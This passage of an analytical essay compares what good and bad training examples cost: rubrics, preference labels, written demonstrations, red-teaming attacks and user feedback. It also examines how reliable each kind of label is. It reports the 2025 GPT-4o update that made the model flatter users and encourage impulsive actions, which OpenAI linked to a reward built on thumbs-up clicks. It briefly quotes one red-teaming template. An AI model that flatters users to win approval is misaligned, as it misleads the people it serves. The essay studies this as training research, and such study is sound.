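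Good rubrics are expensive. Tkachenko and colleagues note that a dataset of them can take hundreds of physicians or bankers to produce, and models don't yet write them as well. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave judge models 1,147 pairs of answers, along with either a human rubric or the judge's own. The judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with the human rubrics, and extra computing didn't close the gap. The models handled stated requirements well but missed unstated ones, such as places to rest on a walking tour for elderly people. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the researchers selected misleading ones, in which the worse answer was often longer or better formatted.

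Models are taking over some of this work too. The Rubricon pipeline drafts five rubrics, keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's, adds missing criteria and removes any that an evasive answer could satisfy. Its scores agreed with those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best competing method's. *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes a method that keeps a machine-written rubric only if it reproduces human preferences between answers. Both methods still need people to provide the standard, the first for testing and the second for filtering.

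Experts also write tasks. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations, on tasks built by experts at the data company Surge AI. Before this training, the model opened neither the inbox nor the messaging app Slack in 74.3% of tasks on a test of office work, although it often needed information from them. Training on tool-use tasks reduced that to 41.2%. Because the model already checked at least one of them in about a quarter of tasks, training could reinforce the habit without anyone writing out the steps. If it had never checked them, it would have had no successful attempt to learn from.

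People also check the labels that models produce. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes a check that trains a model twice on the same pairs, once with labels derived from written rules and once with a judge model's labels. Any difference in behaviour then comes from the labels, not the answers.

Human checks can also improve a machine judge. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that using models alone to clean up a preference dataset improved their reward model by only 0.1 points, while human checking improved it by 2.3. Showing the machine judges similar examples that people had already labelled gained 0.9 points over using the judges alone. Human data helped here by guiding the judge, whereas Banerjee and colleagues gained nothing by adding it to the training set.

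The human labels had to be made carefully. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 3.2 points when people also had notes on what a good answer needed, and had to check facts with a search engine and run code to test it. Each of those labels takes much longer to make than a quick flag.

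## What a usable example of each kind costs

The people who labelled Skywork's preference data took between 10 seconds and five minutes to judge each pair of answers. Liu and colleagues estimate that this cost $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, which covers only the judging. The answers came free from more than 40 public sources, and some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay. Other published prices also leave things out, so comparing them requires checking what each one covers.

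### Published prices for judging answers

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates the price of one human judgment at $0.67. Google's labelling service charged $0.11 for every 50 words, and the researchers multiplied that rate by the 304 words in a comparison. They note that the estimate excludes the cost of training annotators and the higher pay of experts. Raghavendra and colleagues cite the $0.67 as what the labels cost, although it was calculated from a list price.

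*HRLAIF* (2024) reports ¥6.3 (about $0.90) for a pair labelled by three people, or roughly $0.30 per judgment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, reports that as of 2026 one human preference costs about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a model's judgment costs less than a cent.

| Source | Date of price | What the buyer gets | Price | What the price leaves out |
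|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 2022 | One red-teaming conversation | $1.50–$1.90 | Independent review |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | 2023 | One judgment of a pair | $0.67 | Training, expert pay |
| *HRLAIF* | 2024 | Three judgments of a pair | about $0.90 | Producing the answers |
| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | One judgment of a pair | $0.10–$0.70 | Producing the answers, researchers' time |
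| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2026 | One human preference | $1 to over $10 | Not itemised |

These prices are all for judging answers or attacking a model, not for having a person write a good answer.

Developers often buy labels in bulk from a vendor. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over roughly six weeks. At $1 to $10 each, that would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 preferences, but not all would be usable. Buyers usually discard more of the early batches because they and the vendor are still working out the instructions. If a developer discards the first two of six equal batches, each remaining label costs 50% more.

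### The price of a successful attack

Failed attempts matter even more in red teaming. The general rule is

$$\text{price of a usable example} = \frac{\text{price of an attempt}}{\text{yield}}.$$

Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their crowdworkers $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. The workers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful, so each success cost between $4.29 and $5.43. At those rates, all 38,961 attempts would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000 in pay and produced about 13,600 successes.

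The same conversations produced comparison pairs much more cheaply, because workers chose the more harmful of two replies at every turn. A one-turn conversation gave one comparison for $1.50 to $1.90, and a four-turn conversation gave four for $0.38 to $0.48 each. Most comparisons therefore cost well under a dollar, while a serious failure costs about $5. In many of the comparisons, however, both replies were harmless.

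The $5 figure also relies on workers' own reports of success. If an independent check rejected half of the reported successes, the price would double to between $8.57 and $10.86, excluding the cost of the check. Because the researchers paid a fixed fee for each set of conversations, some crowdworkers earned more per hour by reusing one template with small changes, which gave the researchers many near-identical attempts.

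Pay has changed a lot since 2022, so these prices are more useful when converted into working time. Workers could complete at least ten conversations an hour, or one every six minutes. Since 35% of conversations produced a successful attack, each success took about 17 minutes of paid work. If someone on the same wage could write a good answer and have it checked in less time than that, the good answer was cheaper. Many of InstructGPT's demonstrations probably met that condition, since half of the demonstrations for contractors' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

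### Advertised pay in late 2026

Advertised pay for red teaming is now much higher. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects hourly rates from the public job boards of companies that recruit people to train AI. On 4 December 2026, the median for red-teaming jobs open to US residents was $90 an hour. The medians by platform were $50 at Mercor, $63 at Alignerr, $95 at Handshake AI and $150 at AfterQuery.

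These rates are high for the industry. The site's front page, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), gives a median of $50 across 3,262 advertised rates for all kinds of work in all countries. Rating a model's answers seems to pay closer to that median. AITraining.jobs listed a "Prompt & Response Evaluator" job with the platform micro1 at $40 to $70 an hour.

One example of pay for writing comes from 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese news feature in which an unemployed content marketer saw an advertisement for writing work at $45 an hour or more that led to Mercor. On these figures, an hour of attacking a model can cost more than an hour of writing for it. The advertisements of 2026 don't fit the belief that failures come from cheap labour and good answers from expensive labour, though that belief may have been reasonable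 in 2022.

Advertised rates are an imperfect guide to what developers pay, because they don't show how many people get the job or how many hours those people work. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also reports rates of $150 an hour or more, but describes the work as precarious and the platforms as middlemen. A developer has to cover the platform's share as well as the worker's pay, so an hour probably costs the developer more than the advertised rate.

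The cost of an example also depends on where the workers live. In 2023, crowdworkers who labelled safety data for researchers at Peking University earned an estimated average of $7 to $9 an hour, about twice the local average or more. A developer who compares the cost of a bad example from one country with that of a good example from another may mostly be measuring the difference in wages.

### The price of a written answer

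Raghavendra and colleagues estimate that a human demonstration costs $0.50 to $1.00. That is far too low for a careful chatbot answer, because the figures come from datasets for natural language inference, in which a program reads a passage and decides whether a further sentence is true, false or neither. The worker only has to write that sentence. Including validation, an example cost about $0.50 in SNLI, $0.64 in MultiNLI and $1.00 in Adversarial NLI.

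The $1.00 figure is especially unsuitable as the top of a price range for good examples. Workers on Adversarial NLI had to write sentences that a model would classify wrongly, so $1.00 is the price of finding a failure. It also suggests that failures can cost more than ordinary examples of the same kind, although Adversarial NLI also used longer passages than SNLI.

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a human demonstration costs one to two times as much as a preference label, but their own figures of $0.50 and $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a label give a range of three-quarters to one and a half times. They also simulated ratios of five and ten to one, which are probably closer to the truth for long answers.

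According to 凤凰网, Katya and several hundred others wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. At $45 an hour, a three-hour task would cost $135 before the review. That amount covers more than the ideal answer, because a developer can also use the question to collect a model's answers and the criteria to grade them.

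The following calculation estimates the cost of an everyday demonstration and a specialist one. The everyday rate is the job board's median for all work, and the specialist rate is the $150 an hour that Bianet reports for highly qualified people. The times and the acceptance rate are assumptions. The developer pays in full for rejected answers.

| | Everyday question | Specialist task |
|---|---|---|
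| Hourly rate | $50 | $150 |
| Writing | 30 minutes, $25 | 3 hours, $450 |
| Review | 6 minutes, $5 | 30 minutes, $75 |
| Share accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Price of a usable answer | $33 | $583 |

Checking fewer answers would lower these prices. The Peking University researchers checked at least a tenth of each batch and accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. If a developer reviewed only one everyday answer in ten, the price would drop from $33 to about $28. Most of the money pays for writing the answer, so cheaper review would do little to narrow the price difference between a written answer and a quick flag.

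### Is the gap between good and bad, or between writing and judging?

The usual comparison is between a good answer that costs $33 to write and a model's bad answer that someone flags in a minute or two. The next table separates the effect of writing from the effect of quality by giving the cost of good and bad examples, each either written by a person or elicited from a model. It assumes everyone earns $50 an hour and leaves out the small cost of running the model.

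| | Authored | Elicited |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $33 | $3.33 |
| Bad | $7.41 | $3.33 by sampling, $14.29 by red teaming |

The authored good example is the everyday demonstration from the previous table. For an authored bad example, a worker spends six minutes writing a poor reply and a reviewer spends two minutes checking it, again with 90% accepted. For sampling, the model answers ordinary prompts and a person takes two minutes to judge each reply. Half of the replies are acceptable. Red teaming takes six minutes per attempt and succeeds 35% of the time.

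On these assumptions, getting a good answer about the barking dog from a model instead of a writer saves $30, and collecting a bad answer from the model instead of a good one saves nothing more. The large saving in the usual comparison comes from judging answers instead of writing them, so a developer can get it with either kind of example. Editing a model's answer falls in between and would cost about $15, with ten minutes of editing and six of review.

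The equal prices for sampled examples follow from assuming that the model is right half the time. In general, if judging a reply costs $c$ and a share $p$ of the replies is acceptable, a good example costs $c/p$ and a bad one costs $c/(1-p)$. If judging a reply takes two minutes at $50 an hour, $c$ is $1.67.

| Share of replies that are acceptable | Price of a good example | Price of a bad example |
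|---|---|---|
| 20% | $8.33 | $2.08 |
| 50% | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| 90% | $1.85 | $16.67 |
| 99% | $1.68 | $166.67 |

Bad examples are cheaper to get from a weak model, as Yao and colleagues argued for models that had not yet had safety training. The reverse is true of a strong model, because nearly all its replies are good. These prices apply when a developer wants only one kind and discards the other. A developer who keeps both pays $1.67 per label, whether the reply is good or bad.

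At these prices, writing a good answer costs less than sampling one when fewer than 5% of the model's replies are acceptable. For collecting bad answers, red teaming is cheaper than using ordinary prompts when fewer than about 12% of ordinary replies are bad.

Bad labels are probably cheaper than good ones even when nobody has to write anything, because a reviewer can reject an answer at the first serious error but has to check all of it before approving it. If a rejection takes 30 seconds and an approval takes three minutes, the labels cost $0.42 and $2.50, a sixfold difference that comes from the labeling alone. But that saving is much smaller than the $30 saved by not writing the answer, and it doesn't help a developer who has to read 99 good replies to find one bad one.

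The difference in checking time also shrinks when people compare two answers, because a single decision labels both.

### Failures cost more as models improve

As a safety team improves its model, the model's failures become harder to find. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) measured this directly in *Adversarial NLI*, over three rounds of data collection. Workers saw a passage and tried to write a sentence that the model would misclassify. Two other people then checked the worker's label, and a third settled any disagreement. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on data that included the new examples.

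| Round | Share of sentences that were confirmed failures | Average attempts per passage | Average time per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 (Wikipedia passages) | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 seconds |

The time per confirmed failure rose by 78% between the first and second rounds. Pay also rose as the rounds got harder, so the price of a failure rose faster than the time. More of the checking was wasted too, since checkers confirmed 62% of apparent failures in the first round but only 49% in the second. In the rest, they didn't confirm the worker's label, so the model may have been right.

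Better models were only part of the reason for the increase. The researchers also raised the limit from five attempts per passage in the first round to ten in later rounds, which by itself pushed up the average. The time fell slightly in the third round, even though failures on Wikipedia passages had become rarer. These were also small models doing a narrow classification task, so we can't use the figures to predict how fast the effort needed per example will rise for chatbots.

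Evidence from chatbots supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Ganguli and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they got larger, judging by an automatic harmlessness score, but the workers' own ratings of their attacks' success showed no clear trend with size. The hardest models to attack were those that wrote 16 replies and showed workers only the two that scored as least harmful. The researchers thought this was partly because the replies were evasive, so the difficulty of getting a model to fail doesn't prove that it is both safe and useful.

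The next table combines falling success rates with the pay figures above. It is still based on ten attempts an hour, which is probably too high for a model that is hard to break.

| Success rate | $20 an hour (Upwork, 2022) | $50 an hour (Mercor, 2026) | $90 an hour (median, 2026) | $150 an hour (AfterQuery, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $5.71 | $14.29 | $25.71 | $42.86 |
| 10% | $20 | $50 | $90 | $150 |
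| 5% | $40 | $100 | $180 | $300 |
| 1% | $200 | $500 | $900 | $1,500 |

At the 2026 median, a failure costs more than a $33 everyday demonstration when the success rate is below 27%, and more than the $583 specialist demonstration when it is below about 1.5%. Paying for red teamers' breaks and counselling would raise these thresholds. Automated attacks could lower the cost of a failure. Ganguli and colleagues called manual red teaming expensive and possibly slow at scale, and planned to compare it with automated methods.

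With a bounty, the developer pays only for successes, but the prize has to be large enough to attract people who will usually fail. At a 1% success rate and six minutes per attempt, one success takes ten hours on average. Someone who could earn $90 an hour elsewhere would want a prize of at least $900, the same as the price in the table. People who take part for fun or reputation may accept less.

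Failures also go out of date. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. A developer therefore has to buy new comparisons for later models and get them on a tight schedule, while the current model is still in use. Written demonstrations don't have this restriction. If three successive models can learn from the same $33 answer, it costs $11 per model. A $5 failure that only the first model would have produced may not be better value.

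Good examples have a similar problem. As models improve, they learn less from everyday demonstrations, so developers look for people who can do things the model can't. That helps explain why Katya's tasks took hours. At the limit of what a model can do, bad examples are expensive because they are hard to find, and good ones are expensive because they are hard to write.

### Specialist subjects

People can flag a bad answer quickly only if they can recognise the mistake. Ganguli and colleagues found that some attacks produced answers about weapons or chemistry, and they couldn't tell whether their crowdworkers knew enough to judge them. Someone without that knowledge may flag an answer that would be useless to a criminal, or miss one that would be harmful. The researchers suggested hiring organisations with the relevant expertise, which would make red teaming more expensive.

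Experts' rates vary widely between platforms. For medicine and nursing, AITraining.jobs found a median of $180 an hour at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. For law, medians ranged from $20 at RWS TrainAI Community to $141 at IXO. These figures cover all countries, so some of the difference reflects where the platforms hire. But even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. A developer's choice of supplier can therefore affect the price as much as the choice between good and bad examples.

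Experts don't seem to charge less for finding faults than for creating material. One AITraining.jobs advertisement, *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr*, was for people to grade the failures of AI coding agents, such as weak tests. The median for all coding and software evaluation was $60, according to the site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026). Another of its advertisements, *Geophysics Expert*, offered $80 to $90 for designing and reviewing tests based on mineral exploration data. Any saving in specialist work therefore has to come from needing less of the experts' time.

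If an expert on $150 an hour takes 15 minutes to judge a model's answer, one judgment costs $37.50, more than the $33 everyday demonstration. If half of the model's answers are acceptable, a good or bad example costs $75, compared with $583 for a written one. Sampling a good example is cheaper than writing one as long as more than about 6% of the answers are acceptable. So judging is still cheaper than writing in specialist subjects, but a bad example there can cost more than a good one elsewhere.

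Some developers avoid paying experts by using models to help with the judging. Liu and colleagues found that people without specialist knowledge couldn't easily judge some pairs, and they saw models with search and other tools as the only practical alternative to paying experts. Hiring experts can also be slow. According to Lambert, developers have to book mathematical and coding work with vendors weeks in advance.

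### Reports from users

Users are the cheapest source of bad examples. When a user gives an answer a thumbs-down, the developer gets a realistic prompt, a bad answer and a first judgment of it for free, without needing a red teamer to write the prompt.

The developer still has to find out which reports are usable. A user may report an answer because it was wrong, slow or a correct refusal. If a reviewer on $50 an hour spends one minute on each report and finds one usable failure in every five, each usable failure costs $4.17. The one-in-five yield is hypothetical, but the result suggests that "free" complaints could cost about as much as a successful attack did in 2022. They would still be much cheaper than red teaming at 2026 rates.

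Users can supply good examples in the same way. If four out of five thumbs-up clicks mark an answer worth keeping, a good example costs $1.04 after review. Some products also show two answers and let the user choose. Lambert gives examples from ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, which used people's choices to train its models. But the two ChatGPT answers Lambert was shown were very similar, and choices between such similar answers may be mostly noise.

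Neither icon helps when the model can't produce a good answer. If its answers never mention the local mediation service, the developer still has to pay someone who knows about the service to write one that does.

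## Whether labels on bad outputs are more reliable

Cheap labels on bad outputs save money only if they are correct. If a labeler flags an acceptable answer, the developer pays to train the model away from it. Duan and colleagues argue that bad labels are more trustworthy than good ones because people notice what is wrong more readily than they can say what is best. They cite psychological research on negativity bias, the tendency to react more strongly to bad things than to good ones. Cheng's premise that prohibitions are checkable supports the same conclusion, since anyone can look up a capital city but not which of two answers has the better tone.

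### Harmful answers marked as good

Duan and colleagues' main evidence is the poor quality of the answers people chose. They examined Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, which contains comparisons from red teaming and ordinary requests for help. One automatic classifier flagged 33.88% of the chosen answers as toxic, and another flagged 4.04%. Duan and colleagues say the second flagged fewer because it mainly detects open abuse and misses subtler harm, such as polite advice on how to cheat.

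The first classifier's reliability is doubtful, though. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset Duan and colleagues used for training, it flagged only 46.65% of the answers that people had labelled unsafe, not much more than the 40.71% it flagged in the whole dataset. Either it misses many harmful answers or people wrongly labelled many harmless ones as unsafe. If its results are evidence that the human good labels are unreliable, they are also evidence that the bad labels are.

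In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence because they read about 4,200 of HH's chosen "harmless" answers themselves. Only 11.8% were acceptable refusals or explanations of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or printing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

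The workers hadn't necessarily made a mistake, since Anthropic had asked them only which reply was more harmful.

Duan and colleagues also tested the labels by training Alpaca with DPO on three sets of pairs. Lower harmfulness is better, and the win rate is against the original model.

| Good answers | Bad answers | Harmfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | Labelled by people | −1.02 | 32.4% |
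| Written by the model | Labelled by people | −2.97 | 52.4% |
| Written by the model, chosen by GPT-3.5 | Written by the model, rejected by GPT-3.5 | −0.73 | 45.5% |

Replacing the human-chosen answers with synthetic ones also improved helpfulness and one of two general quality scores, while the other fell slightly. But the synthetic set had 11 good answers per prompt instead of one, and the model wrote them under instructions to behave morally. Because both sets had the same bad answers, the improvement shows that the human-chosen answers were poor but doesn't show whether the bad labels were accurate. The third set changes the bad answers, but also the good ones. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study errors in the bad labels.

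### When the rejected answer is fine

A rejected answer can be perfectly acceptable if the chosen one is better still. How often this happens depends on the model that wrote them. Duan and colleagues give the breakdown for two collections of safety pairs:

| Pair | Llama 2 | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer safe, rejected answer unsafe | 18% | 37% |
| Both safe | 47% | 16% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 47% |

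If a developer treated every rejected answer as unsafe and every chosen answer as safe, the unsafe labels would be wrong for 47% of the Llama 2 pairs and the safe labels for 35%. For the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, the unsafe labels would be wrong 16% of the time and the safe labels 47%. So labels on bad answers are more reliable than labels on good ones in PKU-SafeRLHF, but less reliable in the Llama 2 data.

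The same thing can happen when people judge answers one at a time. Suppose a reviewer judges nine replies in ten correctly, whether the reply is good or bad:

| Share of replies that are bad | "Bad" labels that are correct | "Good" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 99.9% |

When only one reply in a hundred is bad, the reviewer catches nearly all of the bad replies but also flags a tenth of the good ones, so most of its flags are wrong. Labels marking replies as bad in ordinary use therefore become less reliable and more expensive as a model improves. Red teaming helps by raising the share of bad replies. At the 35% success rate of Anthropic's red teamers, 83% of this reviewer's flags would be correct.

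### How often people agree

Researchers usually can't check labels against a known right answer, so they measure how often people agree. Raw agreement can be misleading because people sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, written $\kappa$, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

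Suppose two people each review the same 100 replies and agree on 90. If each flagged 50 replies as bad, they would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is 0.80. If each flagged only 10, they would agree on about 82 by chance, mostly because each passed 90, and kappa is 0.44. Each then flagged only five of the ten replies the other flagged. In checks by Banerjee and colleagues, the pair that agreed more often had the lower kappa. Two judge models agreed on 84% of helpfulness comparisons, with a kappa of 0.44, while a person and one of those models agreed on 76%, with a kappa of 0.50.

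Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 red-teaming conversations for how successfully the attacker had made the model say something bad. They measured agreement among the reviewers and the attacker, who also gave a rating, using Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. On the five-point scale, kappa was only 0.32, partly because it counts a 3 and a 4 as a full disagreement. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, kappa rose to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's rating raised it to 0.55. They described the agreement as poor to fair.

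InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time when comparing outputs. This figure can't be compared directly with 0.49 because it includes agreement by chance. If every comparison was a choice between two outputs with no ties, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa about 0.45. Even that estimate isn't fairly comparable with 0.49, because OpenAI had screened its contractors and asked them a different question.

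A better test would have the same workers judge the same answers. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which describes the dataset behind PKU-SafeRLHF, comes close to this. Workers first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers to each prompt by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness. The kappas below are estimated from the published agreement rates, assuming 50% chance agreement for the rankings.

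| Question | Raw agreement | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer safe? | 81.7% | 0.63 |
| Which answer is less harmful? | 60.9% | 0.22 |
| Which answer is more helpful? | 62.4% | 0.25 |

People agreed much more about whether an answer was unsafe than about which of two answers was more helpful, which fits Duan and colleagues' claim. But they agreed no more about which answer was more harmful than about which was more helpful, even though the rules required them to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. The advantage seems to come from judging one answer against a written list of 14 kinds of harm, not from looking for faults. Asking whether an answer is unsafe also identifies the safe ones, so a developer who buys reliable labels for bad answers this way gets labels for good ones too, at least for safety.

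### Clear violations and borderline cases

Agreement varies widely between examples, which an average rate doesn't show. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed most about prompts designed to be moderately to fairly harmful. One was a question about which objects academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm, which either a nurse or someone in danger might ask. The researchers deliberately included many borderline prompts, so the study doesn't measure how often people disagree in ordinary use.

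People gave higher ratings to prompts about direct dangers, such as harm to children or crime, than to those about psychological or social harm. Participants with more experience of online abuse also tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal participants tended to give lower ones. On their own, these traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

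*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found strong agreement on safe and harmful items but much less on "sensitive" ones. Part of that gap comes from the labeling rule, which also assigned "sensitive" when annotators had no majority. Agreement was lower for models' responses than for prompts, which matters here because a bad example is a response.

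Narrower questions can turn some borderline cases into clear ones. OpenAI's InstructGPT team stopped asking contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful" because answering required too much speculation about how someone would use it. The team instead asked more specific questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. People can answer these questions more consistently, but the answers may matter less. For example, a reply that chocolate is poisonous to dogs contains no violent content, even if the person asking wants to poison a dog.

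### Whose judgement counts

Some disagreements between raters come from their values rather than carelessness. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that reported where raters came from as well as demographics such as age and gender, and found only eight. In six of them, a rater's cultural zone (a group of countries with similar values in international surveys) helped predict their safety ratings even after the researchers accounted for demographics.

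They estimate that a process that ignored culture risked calling about 10% of the items safe when people from some cultural group would consider them unsafe. A culturally narrow group of raters may be right about every answer it flags, but its safe labels are less certain because it can miss such items. However, cultural zone explained only about 5% of the variation between raters, so hiring one person from each region wouldn't capture most of the disagreement.

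The wording of the question can also change the ratings. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated AI-generated images from 0 (safe) to 4 (unsafe). When they were asked how harmful they personally found an image, the averages for different demographic groups ranged from 0.77 to 1.20. When they were asked how harmful other people would find it, the averages were higher and closer together, from 1.15 to 1.36. A developer who asks the second question may get more consistent labels, but those labels are partly guesses about other people's reactions.

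In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), local annotators judge each response by the laws and social norms of the place where people will use the model. They use written standards for borderline cases and can answer "Unsure", which keeps the developer from training on a guess.

Machine judges may label outputs consistently and still fail to apply the developer's policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing view.

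### Careless labels and repetitive attacks

Paying by the task can produce labels of little value even when everyone agrees on them. Anthropic's red teamers reused templates such as "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". If the model complied, it was probably correct to label the output bad, but the developer learned little from the hundredth insult that it hadn't learned from the first. A small group made most of the attacks, so one person's reused template could account for a noticeable part of the dataset.

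Other supposed attacks were harmless questions. Chehbouni and colleagues found workers asking whether time only flows forward and what the model would write in alphabet soup. One of the two replies to each question was still labeled "more harmful". These pairs count as much in training as pairs about violent crime, because the dataset doesn't record severity.

A comparison shows which answer won but not by how much, so even with better workers, the developer can't tell whether correcting a factual error in one answer matters more than improving the style of another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that, for this reason, no method using comparisons alone can reliably find the model people would most prefer.

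Some workers don't read what they label. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label the political stance of Reddit posts. Workers needed an approval rate of at least 98% and 1,000 completed tasks, but several of the most active still answered at random or followed a fixed pattern. The approval rates were uninformative because many employers avoid rejecting work for fear of bad reviews. The paper compared each worker's labels with the majority label from the seven other people who labelled the same post, and removed anyone who agreed less than 25% of the time.

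This check requires several labels per example, so a developer who pays for only one quick flag on each can't use it. It also works best when most answers are clear. On borderline safety questions, a strict threshold could remove honest labelers who hold a minority view.

### The sycophantic ChatGPT update of 2025

Developers can collect clicks from users for almost nothing, but those clicks can mislead them on a large scale. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

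OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said that this and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. How much the clicks contributed to the sycophancy is uncertain because OpenAI gave no figure.

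OpenAI still considered the signal useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought thumbs-up data specifically was risky to include at all. A developer might conclude that it should keep the thumbs-down data and discard the thumbs-up data.

Using only thumbs-down labels would remove the reward for flattery, but the model would still have an incentive to flatter to avoid a thumbs-down. People who enjoy flattery don't complain about it, so flattering answers don't get a bad label. Some may also click thumbs-down on an honest answer. For example, if someone wants to bang on a neighbour's wall at three in the morning and the model advises against it, a thumbs-down penalizes good advice.

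Some of OpenAI's expert testers did notice a problem. They said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because users in a small trial seemed to like it. The testers' few vague warnings were better labels for bad outputs than the clicks of a much larger group.

Complaints that users type into a conversation contain more detail than a click. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback followed an unsatisfying answer. Training on this feedback improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. Showing a strong model the complaint didn't necessarily lead to a better answer than having it try again without the complaint. So feedback can correctly identify a bad answer and still add little to training.

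### Human datasets can differ more than expected

How people produce a label also affects its value. Banerjee and colleagues trained the same three models on several human-labeled datasets. The models improved steadily as the budget grew on HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed written guidelines to compare answers from AI assistants. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), another widely used dataset, made all three models worse than before training. Results for HH fell between the two, even though the test prompts came from HH.

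SHP infers preferences from Reddit scores instead of using labels made for the purpose. It counts one comment as better than another on the same post if it had a higher score despite appearing later. This method is very cheap, and SHP has about 385,000 examples to HelpSteer3's 18,000. But scores also reflect humour, visibility and a community's habits. A "rejected" comment about a barking dog might contain the best advice in the discussion but be less funny than the preferred one.

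Wrong labels may not be the whole explanation. Forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers, and the models first learned to imitate the chosen comments, so the damage could have come from the good examples. Training on SHP also made answer lengths unusually variable. But restricting the topics and filtering by score didn't close the gap, which led Banerjee and colleagues to suspect the preference labels.

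### Which bad labels to trust

Extra reviewers help most where the answer is already fairly clear. If each of three people independently has a 90% chance of being right, their majority is right 97% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the majority is right only 65% of the time, though three reviewers cost three times as much as one. A question of values may have no single right answer for the majority to find.

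Labels on bad outputs are most reliable when people can check them against a fact or a narrow written rule, as with a wrong capital city, a broken format or step-by-step instructions for poisoning a dog. Even these labels need a second check when failures are rare, because a small error rate can then produce more false flags than true ones. Judgements about subtle or context-dependent harm are less reliable, and a developer should record disagreement between labellers instead of forcing a single label. A "rejected" label in a comparison pair or a thumbs-down from a user is even weaker evidence that an answer is bad, and is useful mainly for finding answers to review.

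## How much a model learns from each kind of example

A bad example can be cheap and correctly labelled but teach a model little or nothing. If a chatbot already refuses every request for dog poison, training it on another recipe labelled as bad will hardly change it. A developer therefore has to divide the price of the examples by the improvement they bring. Suppose 1,000 bad examples at $3.33 each raise a test score by half a point, and 1,000 good written answers at $33 each raise it by ten points. A point of improvement then costs $6,660 with bad examples and $3,300 with written answers, even though each bad example costs about a tenth as much.

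Those gains are hypothetical, and real ones are hard to measure because most training mixes good and bad examples. The cleanest measurements come from mathematics, where a program can check each final answer against a key. This lets researchers train one copy of a model only on its correct solutions and another only on its incorrect ones.

### Where the probability goes

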